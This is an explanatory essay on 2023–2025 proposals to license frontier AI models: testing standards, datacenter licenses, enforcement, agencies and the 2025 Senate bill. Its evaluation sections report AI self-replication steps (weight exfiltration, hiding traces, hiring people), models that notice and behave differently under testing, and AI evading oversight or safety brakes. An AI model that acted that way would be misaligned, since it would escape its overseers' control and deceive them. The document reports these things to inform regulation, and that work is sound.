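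The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are also easier to test than Altman's. Altman had named help with novel biological agents, while Anderljung and colleagues described a model that would let a non-expert design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons. Because the paper specifies the user, testers can recruit non-experts, give the model to half of them, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless substitute task. An agency would still have had to decide how large a difference was too large.

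Two of their arguments count against any license that rests on a single test before release. One, which Marcus had raised citing Auto-GPT, is that a model can gain abilities after its release. They added that this can happen without new tools. Users had found that language models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step, and a tester who had worked before that discovery would have underestimated the model. Fine-tuning (further training on specialized data) can have the same effect.

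A dangerous model can also leak before anyone applies to release it. If thieves stole it from the developer's computers, a condition that applied only at release would come too late. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week other people had posted copies on several websites. This risk is a strong reason to attach security conditions to the training of a model.

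They suggested further standards for the most capable models, including a risk assessment before training and a rule against large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. They described these practices as nascent and conceded that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for regulation.

### Drug approval as a model

Of the witnesses in May, Gary Marcus was the clearest about the burden of proof. When Hirono asked what scheme he had in mind, he said he was not an expert but again compared it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He said a developer would "make a safety case", an argument for why the benefits outweigh the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would judge whether it had dealt with the risks.

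The FDA's history shows how much depends on the details he left out. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers to prove in adequate, well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval even if the agency ran out of time. Nobody proposing an AI license in 2023 specified whether a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The FDA now works to target dates, usually about ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, so manufacturers know roughly how long the wait should be.

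Drug trials also fix in advance which outcome will count as success. OpenAI apparently did not do this for GPT-4. When Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked how the company decides that a model is safe enough, Altman said that OpenAI used part of the time after training for "deciding also what the standards were going to be". He gave no reason to think that the company bent its standards to fit the results, but an outside reviewer would have had no way to check. A licensing agency could have solved this problem by agreeing on the standards with the developer before training ended.

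The comparison with drug approval is weaker in other respects. A manufacturer asks the FDA to approve a drug for a stated condition, and the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a terrorist might use it to harm people who don't use it themselves. A regulator would therefore have to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, which cannot be done with a clinical trial. Microsoft's "permitted uses" would have helped only with the problem of many uses, and only if the developer could keep customers to the permitted ones.

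A further objection is that trials cannot find everything a foundation model can do. Anderljung and colleagues considered exhaustive testing nearly impossible because a model might turn out to be good at so many things. They quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. If so, Marcus's review before a system reaches a hundred million people would catch more than a laboratory test, but the first million people would use the system before some of its capabilities were known. Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem with rare side effects, and they continue to monitor drugs after approval, as Marcus wanted an agency to do for AI.

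He also raised a difficulty specific to AI. If the answers to a test were in the model's training data, a high score shows only that the model has memorized them. Testers therefore need to know what is in the training data, and Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew this for GPT-4. A license modeled on FDA approval would have had to require developers to disclose their training data confidentially to the agency. None of the May or September proposals listed this as a condition.

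A year later, supporters of the FDA approach still thought it needed much preparation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favored seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI, made three recommendations it considered urgent if such a system was to work within a few years. It made four more that it said governments should seriously pursue before applying the system to frontier models.

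The table compares the conditions. "Developer" in the last column means that an applicant with inconclusive evidence would not get a license.

| Proposal | Pass mark | Tester | Deadline for a decision | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, answer to Kennedy | Thresholds promised, none given | Company or agency, plus independent experts | None | Developer, by implication |
| Microsoft | None; release depends on assessed risk | Internal and external experts | None | Developer, by implication |
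| Blumenthal and Hawley | None; programs must exist | Not specified; oversight body may audit | None | Unclear |
| Marcus | Benefits outweigh harms | Outside scientific reviewers | None | Developer |
| Anderljung and colleagues | None; a scale of responses to risk | Developer and external experts | None | Developer under licensing, authority under supervision |

### What testers could measure in 2023 and in 2025

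The closest thing to Altman's self-replication test in 2023 was the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) evaluation of GPT-4, which Microsoft had cited in its paper. Altman called it a "preliminary" evaluation of whether the model could take certain autonomous actions. According to the GPT-4 System Card, ARC connected the model to software that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then tested it on tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources on its own.

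An agency could not have relied on that finding to grant a license. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 for the tasks, so it may have missed abilities that a determined user could have brought out. It also tested early versions, which were limited because they handled shorter texts and were worse at solving problems than the version OpenAI released. A usable license condition would at least have required testers to examine the final model.

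In June 2023, OpenAI said it was still "exploring and building" evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The existing automated tests it listed covered erotic content, hateful content and self-harm, among other topics. Those tests measured how often a model produced something objectionable, which was useful for running ChatGPT, but they did not test for the danger Altman had described to Kennedy.

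Testers had much better ways to measure self-replication by April 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running there. Testers score a model on 20 families of tasks drawn from these parts. The best-scoring model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest version of each task counted. Models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

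In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It still thought an attempt at self-replication would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

Altman wanted percentages like these in 2023, but they do not translate directly into a pass mark. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four steps, with one try at each, would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The real figure could be much higher, because software can retry a failed step, or much lower, because a cloud provider might notice and close the account. To refuse licenses above some level of risk, a regulator would first have to estimate how test scores relate to what happens outside the test. The two can differ widely, as the institute reported a 60% score but found escape unlikely.

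Anderljung and colleagues also warned in 2023 that a model may behave differently in testing and in use, and better testing tools have not solved this problem. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it was probably being tested. Even if a developer honestly reported such a model's good behavior in tests, the agency would not know how the model behaved when it took the situation to be real.

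The institute's 2025 scores are also likely out of date, because developers have since released more capable models. An agency that used these tests would have to rerun them on every new model and write harder tasks as scores approached 100%.

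## How a license would have been enforced

A developer that expected to fail an agency's tests, or did not want to wait for the results, might have trained its model without applying for a license. Officials would then have needed a way to detect this and the power to act on it. The proposals of 2023 covered detection more fully than enforcement powers, mostly because of Microsoft's May paper.

### A second license, for datacenters

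Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, usually in one place, and Microsoft reasoned that an agency could monitor datacenters more easily than it could monitor developers. Microsoft modeled its second proposed license, for datacenter operators, partly on the regulation of telecommunications networks. Applicants would have to meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", a term Microsoft's paper does not define. They might also have to comply with export controls, which limit sending sensitive technology abroad.

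Developers, in turn, would have to use only licensed datacenters. They could choose among several vendors, or build their own site and get a license for it. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, had a commercial interest in who qualified for a license.

Microsoft was inconsistent about whether this second license covered training. A chart in the paper lists a license for "training and deployment", but the heading above the detailed proposal refers only to "testing or deployment". Under the heading's wording, a developer could have trained a model in an unlicensed datacenter and moved it to a licensed one for testing. Microsoft probably meant to include training, since it also wrote about the datacenters where models are "developed and deployed". A law would have needed to be clear on this point, because training is the stage that depends most on rare equipment. Microsoft noted that running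 a finished model does not require the same highly specialized infrastructure.

License holders would have had a continuing duty to protect the models on their machines from attack and to share information about threats with developers and the regulator. In sensitive cases, they would also have had to know who was using a model. Microsoft took this idea from "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify customers' identities, judge how risky each customer is and watch for suspicious transactions.

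### An unlicensed training run, step by step

Suppose a company without a license rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, on the same assumptions as the Iowa example, and performs about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose also that Congress has set a threshold low enough to require a license for this run. Under Microsoft's proposal, events might go like this:

1. The company opens an account with a licensed datacenter operator, which checks its identity. Microsoft discussed these checks mainly for people using a finished model, but it added that they could help regulators "get comfortable" that developers held the right licenses. The operator could therefore ask to see one. Microsoft did not propose that it must turn away a customer who had none.
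2. Training begins. The operator can see how many chips the customer is using, and for how long, without reading the customer's data. Few other jobs keep 10,000 connected chips busy for weeks.
3. The operator tells the regulator. Microsoft called this "one possible approach": operators would report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.
4. The regulator compares the report with its list of licenses and with the advance notices that developers have filed. It finds no match and investigates.

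Microsoft's account ends with the investigation. Microsoft did not propose a deadline for the operator's report, which could come too late to be useful. If a training run took three months and the operator reported it when sending the first monthly bill, a two-month investigation would end on the day the company finished its model. Microsoft also did not propose that the regulator could order the operator to cut off the company, or make the company delete what it had trained.

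It also did not specify how much compute would trigger a report. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay below that figure is a crime. An AI rule would need both a reporting threshold and a ban on splitting work to stay below it. If operators had to report any customer that used more than 10²⁴ operations, the company in the example would reach the line on its twelfth day. It could avoid a report by using nine accounts, switching to a new one every 11 days and copying the partly trained model across each time. The operator would notice only if it could tell that one customer was behind all nine, which is a good argument for serious identity checks.

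Microsoft's proposed system would work less well if a developer owned its chips. A developer with both licenses would be reporting on itself. One that bought chips quietly and applied for neither license would have no datacenter operator to report it. The chip seller would know about the purchase, but Microsoft's proposal gave sellers no role.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered part of this gap by requiring companies to report computing clusters they acquired or owned with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about 32 times that of the hypothetical Iowa machine. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Neither measure required a license, and the cloud rule would not have applied to an American company renting American chips.

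### Safety brakes

Microsoft proposed a separate rule for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a water system. Developers would have to build in a "safety brake" that could detect unintended behavior and disconnect the AI, and companies using the systems would have to test them regularly. The systems would also have to run in licensed datacenters, whose operators could intervene if the safety brake failed.

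An AI system that balances supply and demand on a regional grid might start shutting down substations for no good reason. The first safeguard might be software that recognizes commands outside the normal range, disconnects the AI and returns control to the staff. If that failed, the datacenter operator could stop the system from outside. But a datacenter operator cannot easily tell a strange grid command from a sensible one, so the power company would probably have to alert it. Microsoft expected "close and regular coordination" between the two companies and their regulators.

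Microsoft compared the brake to an elevator's. A stopped elevator is safe, but a power grid needs constant adjustment, so cutting off the AI could cause a blackout unless trained staff or simpler software took over at once. Microsoft did not list such a fallback among its requirements.

Microsoft considered the objection that a sufficiently capable AI might work around its safety brakes. It answered that testers had found GPT-4 and Claude unable to evade human oversight, but that finding covered only the models of 2023. For later models Microsoft relied on the frontier license, so the brakes would have depended on the licensing agency's ability to recognize a model that could defeat them.

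At the September hearing, Nvidia's Dally suggested that wherever an AI's output could cause grievous harm, a person should stand between the output and the harm. This is stricter than a brake because people would have to approve a machine's actions beforehand instead of only being able to interrupt them. Prior approval is safer where there is time for it, but people cannot approve adjustments that a system has to make several times a second.

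Blumenthal and Hawley also called for "safety brakes", but they used the term differently. In the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, it includes telling people when AI is making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review, which would help someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software. In September Smith credited the senators with recognizing the need for brakes on critical systems, although their text does not mention power grids or shutdowns.

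### What changed in Smith's September testimony

Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for September 12, kept both licenses. He changed some of the terms.

| Measure | Microsoft, May | Smith, September |
|---|---|---|
| License for frontier models | Endorsed | "Appropriate for Congress to consider" |
| License for datacenter operators | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls | Possible condition of the datacenter license | Separate measure alongside it |
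| Developer's notice of large training runs | Expected | Possible |
| Operator's reports of large compute use | Possible | Not mentioned |
| Effect on open-source models | Not discussed with the license | Needs careful thought |

Microsoft had not made licensing a lower priority than its other measures. Smith discussed safety brakes and customer checks before the frontier license, but the May paper had also put brakes first. His introduction placed licensing under the first of his three goals for Congress. He was firmer in person than in writing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, he told Blumenthal that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not sufficient to address every issue. He compared it to a driver's license and said that a company could not make a model available "until you pass through that gate".

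The most important change for enforcement was that Smith left out the report from datacenter operators. Without it, the regulator would depend on developers to give notice of their training runs, and a developer avoiding the license would not do so. Smith may have left it out only to save space, since a footnote referred senators to the May paper for details. His comparison to driving also put the license check at release, when a regulator needs less help because companies usually announce their products.

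Microsoft posted Brad Smith's testimony on its blog as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), with an editor's note quoting his praise for the senators' framework as "a strong and positive step". GeekWire was more cautious. Its reporter wrote in *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes* that Smith had agreed with the framework "in principle", and the headline mentioned brakes but not licenses.

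### Taking a license away

Senator Graham proposed license revocation at the May hearing. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he suggested that a company would have reason to behave well "if you could actually be taken out of business". Altman agreed, but they did not discuss what would happen after an agency revoked a license.

A developer could switch off access to a model that runs only on its own computers. Every organization that had built a product on the model would then lose access, including hospitals or schools that had done nothing wrong. An agency might hesitate to cause that much disruption over a missed report, and developers would know it. The agency's threats would be more believable if it could also impose smaller penalties.

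The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Graham's example of a licensing agency, can issue a notice of violation, fine a plant's owner, change the terms of a license or suspend it, and revoke it as a last resort. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant restarted two years later under the same owner. An AI agency might likewise have stopped sales of a model while its developer fixed a fault.

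Revoking a license would not have removed copies of a model from other people's computers if the developer had published the weights or someone had stolen them. Microsoft conceded that it was "currently trivial" to move weights across borders. The recall power that Marcus wanted an agency to have would have had the same limit, because a software maker can recall only the copies it can still reach. For downloadable models, the agency would have had to do most of its enforcement before release.

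Neither Graham nor Altman said whether revocation would apply to one model or to the whole company. A company that lost permission for one model could sell an older one and train a replacement, but losing all its licenses would force it to stop developing frontier models.

### Audits and state attorneys general

The senators relied mainly on audits for inspection. Their oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this power would end once a company had its license. The senators probably did not intend this, because they also required developers to maintain their safety programs, which someone would have to check. A statute would need to authorize inspections, preferably unannounced, after a license was granted.

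Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor at the September hearing, called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies turn into box-checking exercises. He said they were no substitute for liability when AI systems harm the public. His criticism applies well to a rule that requires only that a company have a testing program, but less well to Marcus's version, in which officials would examine the models and data and run their own tests.

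Either version would have needed capable staff. Blumenthal warned in May that companies would "run circles around" agencies that lacked money and scientific expertise, even if Congress created ten of them. Under the framework, state attorneys general might have made up for a weak federal body. Blumenthal and Hawley were both former state attorneys general, and in September Blumenthal spoke of their "deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 offers a precedent, since it lets states sue alongside the Federal Trade Commission.

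The framework is more tentative than Blumenthal was. It proposes only "considering" whether to give state attorneys general authority alongside the oversight body. Having many enforcers would make it harder for a company to escape by influencing one agency, but the company might face different interpretations of the same license in different states. The senators did not specify whether a state could sue over a missing license or only over harm to its residents.

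### Hawley's alternative: let people sue

In May, Hawley had been skeptical of relying on an agency, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He suggested that Congress could give harmed individuals a federal right to sue, known as a private right of action, and allow class actions. People who had received false medical or election information from an AI could then take their evidence to court. He asked how IBM would like a lawsuit for $100 billion, and thought the threat alone would change companies' behavior.

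Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. He supported clearer laws on the subject. Marcus disagreed with Hawley more directly, saying the plan would make "a lot of lawyers wealthy" but that lawsuits can take a decade or more, which is too slow for many of the harms he worried about. He also thought existing law left gaps. Courts could deal with a single false statement, for example, but not with a foreign actor who produced billions of them. It was also unsettled whether AI companies were protected by Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Hawley replied that Congress could easily fix that.

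Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, and Hawley's idea has advantages over a license. Victims can sue even if regulators have missed the problem or grown too close to the industry. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents.

But a lawsuit requires a victim, a provable cause and a defendant who can pay. Suppose a model helps someone cause a disaster that costs $500 billion, and its developer is worth $30 billion. The court can collect only $30 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no financial reason to prevent the other $470 billion of damage. Lawsuits are therefore least effective at deterring the severe dangers that Altman and Microsoft cited in support of licensing. For common, traceable harms, such as a chatbot's false accusation against a named person, lawsuits make more sense than licensing.

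By September, one framework combined the two approaches. It calls for both "oversight body enforcement and private rights of action" when AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. It would also have Congress clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Its requirement for strong conflict-of-interest rules reflects Hawley's concern about agencies. Crowell & Moring warned that the right to sue could bring "a spate" of lawsuits against AI companies.

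The right to sue would have depended on harm, so nobody could have used it against a company that trained a model without a license but hurt no one. Only the government could have enforced the license requirement itself.

The senators evidently meant licensed companies to remain open to lawsuits, but courts sometimes rule that federal approval blocks them. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims over its safety. A year later it let a patient sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. The outcomes differed partly because the statutes were worded differently, so Congress would have had to write an AI law carefully to require licenses without blocking lawsuits.

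### Penalties, appeals and models trained abroad

None of the proposals set a penalty for training or releasing a model without a license. A fine would need to be large compared with the profit from the model, or a company could treat it as a business expense. Congress could also have made executives personally liable, or given the agency power to seize the model.

The proposals did not provide for appeals either. A developer could probably have challenged a refusal or a revocation in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It would have been difficult to decide whether the model could be sold during the case. Allowing sales could keep a dangerous model available for years, while blocking them could let an agency's mistake ruin a small company before a judge heard the case.

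Models trained abroad were the largest gap in enforcement. Durbin said in May that an American agency would have no authority over "what's going to bombard us from outside the United States". The framework called for export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, but export controls would not stop foreign models from entering the United States. Smith suggested that allied countries accept each other's safety evaluations, as they do for aircraft, but this would help only with countries that joined.

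The datacenter license Microsoft proposed might have limited the use of some foreign models, because an American cloud company could have refused to host a model that lacked a license. The license could not have stopped people from downloading such a model and running it on their own machines.

Altman and Dally disagreed about how much control Washington had over training elsewhere. Altman told Durbin that the United States could set some international standards because of the chip supply chain and its power over the companies involved. Dally, whose company designed most of the chips, testified that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had made to comply with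 American export rules. DeepSeek did depend on American technology, as Altman had argued, but the limits on that technology had not prevented the model, and an American license for training would not have applied to it.

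## Who would have issued licenses, and which bills provided for it

Altman, Microsoft and the two senators wanted Congress to create a new federal body to grant and enforce licenses, while IBM and Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Supporters of a new body wrote almost nothing about who would lead it, how Congress would pay for it, or what it would have to find before granting a license.

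### Three versions of a new agency

Altman's proposed agency would have had the most power, but his description of it was the shortest and did not specify whether it would be an independent commission or part of a department. In a summary of the May hearing, the law firm Pillsbury reported that Altman and Marcus both wanted a nimble agency staffed by experts who could respond to new technology faster than Congress could legislate. Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, as supporters of the idea of an AI agency.

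Microsoft proposed a narrower role for the new agency, which would license AI models and datacenters. Microsoft's paper left the applications built on them to existing agencies and courts. If a hospital's AI system gave dangerous advice, the hospital's usual regulators would examine how the hospital had used it, and the new agency would examine the model. The Department of Homeland Security would also be involved in critical infrastructure, because its secretary already decides which infrastructure counts as critical.

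Microsoft wanted existing agencies to carry out its near-term proposals. It suggested a program office at NIST to support the agency's risk framework, and an executive order requiring companies that sell critical AI systems to the government to attest that they follow the framework. A president could have ordered both without Congress, but only Congress could have created the licensing agency.

Blumenthal and Hawley asked for an "independent oversight body" to handle licensing. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the body would also report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including on employment, and run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and serious incidents.

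The senators did not define "independent". In federal law it usually describes a commission whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president cannot dismiss over a policy disagreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Even there the protection has proved uncertain, since President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, according to Hanson without giving a cause. The senators may have cared as much about independence from the companies, since they wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

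### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor

Graham compared AI to nuclear power to make one point, that nobody may build a reactor without permission. The commission's procedure shows how much else a licensing law has to settle. Congress wrote the basic test into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which a plant must provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety. The government has since added detailed technical rules about what that requires. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through the process like this:

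1. In March 2008 Southern Nuclear, a power company, applied for licenses to build and run the reactors. It submitted an analysis of possible accidents and a report on environmental effects.
2. The commission's engineers checked the application against the rules and sent the company questions. The company paid for their time by the hour.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress established by law, reviewed the application separately and advised the commissioners.
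4. Opponents raised objections before a board of administrative judges. The commissioners also held a hearing of their own, which the law requires even if nobody objects.
5. In February 2012 the commissioners voted four to one to grant the licenses.
6. Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2013.

The first of the two reactors began commercial operation in July 2023, two months after Graham's remarks. Most older American plants needed a permit to build and then a separate license to operate. Altman and Microsoft wanted a license to cover both development and release, and could have copied that arrangement.

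The AI proposals had no equivalent of "adequate protection", the standard in nuclear licensing. They listed tests and safety programs but not what the agency would have to conclude before issuing a license. The nuclear standard is brief, but it defines the purpose of the commission's rules and gives courts something to review. A similarly brief phrase in a new AI law would now leave more of the interpretation to judges, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

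An AI licensing agency would also have had difficulty copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hearings. The commission generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor have enough at stake to ask for a hearing, but AI models have no equivalent group of nearby residents. If Congress let anyone object, the agency could face hundreds of petitions over each model, while limiting hearings to the developer would leave nobody outside the agency to argue against the license. Either way, some evidence, such as a model's instructions for making a pathogen, would have to stay secret.

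The reactor comparison is weakest on speed. Southern Nuclear waited nearly four years for its licenses. OpenAI's newest language model four years before it released GPT-4 was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. An agency working at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pace would have approved models long after developers no longer wanted to sell them.

### Staff and money

Blumenthal, who supported regulation, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientists. He told the May hearing that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and his examples included the FDA and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

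Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and he offered to recommend other people. The offer raised a problem, because in 2023 many of the people who understood frontier models best worked for the companies that would need licenses, or had recently left them.

Microsoft alone had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI for its own products, according to its paper. They had reviewed about 600 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, almost 150 of them in the preceding 11 months. Unless Congress exempted it, a federal agency would have had to compete for the same people with a general pay scale that ended at $183,500 a year in 2023.

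Money for the reviews themselves might have been easier to find. If 15 specialists spent six months on each model, about as long as OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4, each review would take roughly 15,000 hours. At $300 an hour, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate in 2023, the developer would owe $4.5 million. Altman said that year that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so a developer could have afforded the fee. To review ten models a year, the agency would need 75 full-time specialists, plus inspectors, lawyers and people to design new tests.

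The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects fees from the owners of more than 90 reactors, but an AI agency funded this way might have had only five or six large payers. If one of them stopped developing frontier models, or threatened to, the agency could lose much of its income. Regular funding from Congress would have avoided this dependence but exposed the agency's budget to lobbying every year. None of the 2023 proposals chose between fees and appropriations.

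### An international agency above the national one

Altman and Marcus also told senators that they supported an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Pillsbury. In the May transcript from Tech Policy Press, Marcus also suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would be "global, international and neutral" but devoted to AI safety. Such a body would do research rather than send inspectors as the IAEA does.

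On May 22, 2023, six days after the hearing, OpenAI expanded on the IAEA idea in "Governance of superintelligence," a post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post concerned future systems much more capable even than artificial general intelligence. It proposed an international authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Altman, Brockman, and Sutskever thought that tracking compute and energy use would help, and they expected companies to adopt parts of the system voluntarily before individual countries did.

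They also proposed limiting the authority to existential risk and leaving other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They said companies and open-source projects should remain free to develop models below a significant threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". This is consistent with Altman's testimony, but less enthusiastic about licensing than he had been with Graham the week before.

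The IAEA, which dates from 1957, leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators. Its inspectors count nuclear material to check that countries are not diverting it from power plants to weapons. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a country breaks its commitments, the IAEA can report it to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

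The authority OpenAI proposed would have been stronger than the IAEA, on which it was modeled, because it could have restricted deployment. It would also have needed the consent of the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are and which are among the countries the IAEA constrains least. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of their nuclear material, but the five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

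Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, as OpenAI suggested, but a trained model is easier to hide than plutonium because anyone with its weights can copy them. An international body would have been most useful for monitoring large training runs, but each country would still have needed its own agency to decide which models could go on sale.

### Two bills for a digital commission

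Two groups of senators did write statutory text for a new technology regulator in 2023. Neither bill would have licensed AI models.

Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and Welch introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on May 18, two days after the hearing. Bennet had introduced an earlier version in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Pillsbury described the proposed commission as an independent regulator of technology companies, meant to protect consumers, encourage competition and serve the public. It could have imposed stricter rules on platforms that it considered systemically important. The 2023 version also extended its reach to companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms, which would have covered a service like ChatGPT. The commission could have written rules, investigated companies and fined them, but OpenAI would not have needed its approval to release a new model.

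Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in late July. It would have required the largest platforms, such as those of Google, Meta and Amazon, to get a license from a new bipartisan commission, which could have revoked it for repeated and serious lawbreaking. Graham had told Altman in May that companies would behave better if someone could put them out of business, and the bill applied this idea to social media, search and online shopping.

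A company would have needed that license because of its size, regardless of what its AI models could do. Microsoft might have needed one for its search engine or its social network, LinkedIn. OpenAI was much smaller and would probably not have needed one, even for a model far more capable than GPT-4. The commission would have judged how companies treated their users and competitors, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

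Neither bill became law. They answered some questions that the licensing proposals had left open, such as how commissioners would take office and what penalties they could impose. But both pairs of senators were mainly addressing older complaints about large platforms, and anyone drafting a licensing system for frontier models would have had to add the threshold, the tests and the evidence that applicants must provide.

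### What became of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal had hoped to turn the outline into a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, and CSET cited news reports that it would form the basis of a bill. In June 2023, CSET's executive director told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to check how people used AI and to license AI software.

The senators never introduced a bill containing the whole framework, but they and others introduced parts of it. Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a short bill in June 2023 to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, which was enough to block it. The framework had also called for a ban on explicit deepfake images of real people who had not consented. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, sponsored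 by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, which made publishing such images a crime.

No one received a license under any of these measures. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal on frontier models, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025, two years after their framework (U.S. Senate, 2025).

### What the 2025 bill requires

The bill would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's reporting order. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it and the president signed it. The threshold would therefore be almost as hard to change as any other law, although Altman and Microsoft had both warned that a fixed number would become outdated.

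The Energy Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up an evaluation program, and developers would have to take part. On request, they would have to give the department what it needed to test a system, which could include the code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not sell the system, release it, even as open source, or give outsiders access to it. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

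The department would then test for "adverse AI incidents", the bill's term for events that include loss of control, an enemy's use of the system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who run it. Some of the definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in French would qualify. Testers would try to break a system's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and the developer would receive a formal report of the risks they found.

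The bill does not give the government the power to approve or reject each system, although the headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) gave that impression. It penalizes developers for failing to cooperate, however safe or dangerous their models are. A developer that gives the department everything it asks for can release its model even if testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power plants. A developer that refuses to hand over its model's weights cannot release the model, even if it is harmless.

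This is not a license in the sense of a permission that the government can refuse. The department might still gain some informal control by asking for more material before a release, since a developer that had not answered would be out of compliance. The bill sets no deadline for testing and does not specify whether a developer must wait for the report before releasing a model. Companies might also hesitate to sell a product after federal testers had described its dangers in writing. Chemical Facility Security News, a specialist blog, concluded in its *Review* (2025) that compulsory information and fines together amounted to a de facto regulatory scheme, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation.

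The senators' 2025 bill mentions licensing only as something to study. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and would suggest any needed changes to federal oversight, such as a new agency. In 2023 the senators had wanted companies to seek licenses, but under the 2025 bill Congress would first fund tests and then consider what the law should require.

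As part of its advice, the department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". None of the 2023 proposals had suggested that the government might take over AI companies.

The table compares the 2023 outline with the 2025 bill.

| Part | 2023 outline | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | New independent oversight body | Energy Department |
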